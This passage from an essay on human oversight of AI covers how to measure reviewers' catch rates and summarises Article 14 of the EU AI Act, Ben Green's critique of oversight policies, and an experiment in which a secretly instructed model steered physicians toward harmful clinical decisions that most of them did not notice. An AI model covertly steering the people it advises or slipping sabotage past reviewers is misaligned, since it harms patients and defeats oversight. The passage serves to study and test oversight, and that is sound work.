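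The share of proposals that a reviewer approves says little about this. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful. One reviewer approves everything. Another rejects 9 of the 10 harmful proposals and, by mistake, 10 of the harmless ones. Their approval rates are 100% and 98.1%, but the first lets through ten times as much harm. What matters is

harmful actions carried out = harmful proposals × share of harmful proposals approved

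together with the number of good proposals rejected, since an organisation may drop a reviewer who holds up too much useful work.

Harmful proposals are usually too rare for an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch them from ordinary records alone. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, it would have to go through about 5,000 to find 50 harmful ones, and it would need some way of recognising those its reviewers had missed. It can instead plant 50 known examples among the real proposals. The planted examples have to resemble what a model would propose, or the test will show only that reviewers can spot obvious mistakes.

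Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. These conditions are sensible, but the article doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A provider could supply a clear explanation and a working stop button, and reviewers could still approve nearly every harmful proposal.

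Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a broader objection in 2022 after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable while shifting the blame to the person who signs off its decisions. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. Most of the bail judges described earlier made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, which supports his worry. However, an agency that gathers this evidence may also find cases where oversight does work, as it did with the packers at Alibaba.

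A model that only gives advice can still have a harmful influence. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professional expertise protects against this. In a randomised experiment, 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, their own field, with advice from the same model. The model had secret instructions to steer them towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful ones in the other.

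| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Both conditions included advice, so the comparison does not show how the physicians would have decided without it. But the same people looked like very safe decision-makers with one set of instructions and very unsafe ones with the other. This is strong evidence that testing the overseer alone cannot measure the quality of oversight.

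A test with a well-behaved model is also weak evidence of what would happen with a hostile one. At the rates in this experiment, a model that tried to mislead its users in one case out of 1,000 would lead to harmful decisions in 2.05% of cases, compared with 2% if it never did. That difference is negligible for someone choosing a product by its average results. But when the concern is sabotage, the reviewer is there to catch those rare attempts, and about half of them would succeed. Organisations that rely on human approval to prevent sabotage should therefore test their reviewers with a model instructed to get harmful proposals past them.
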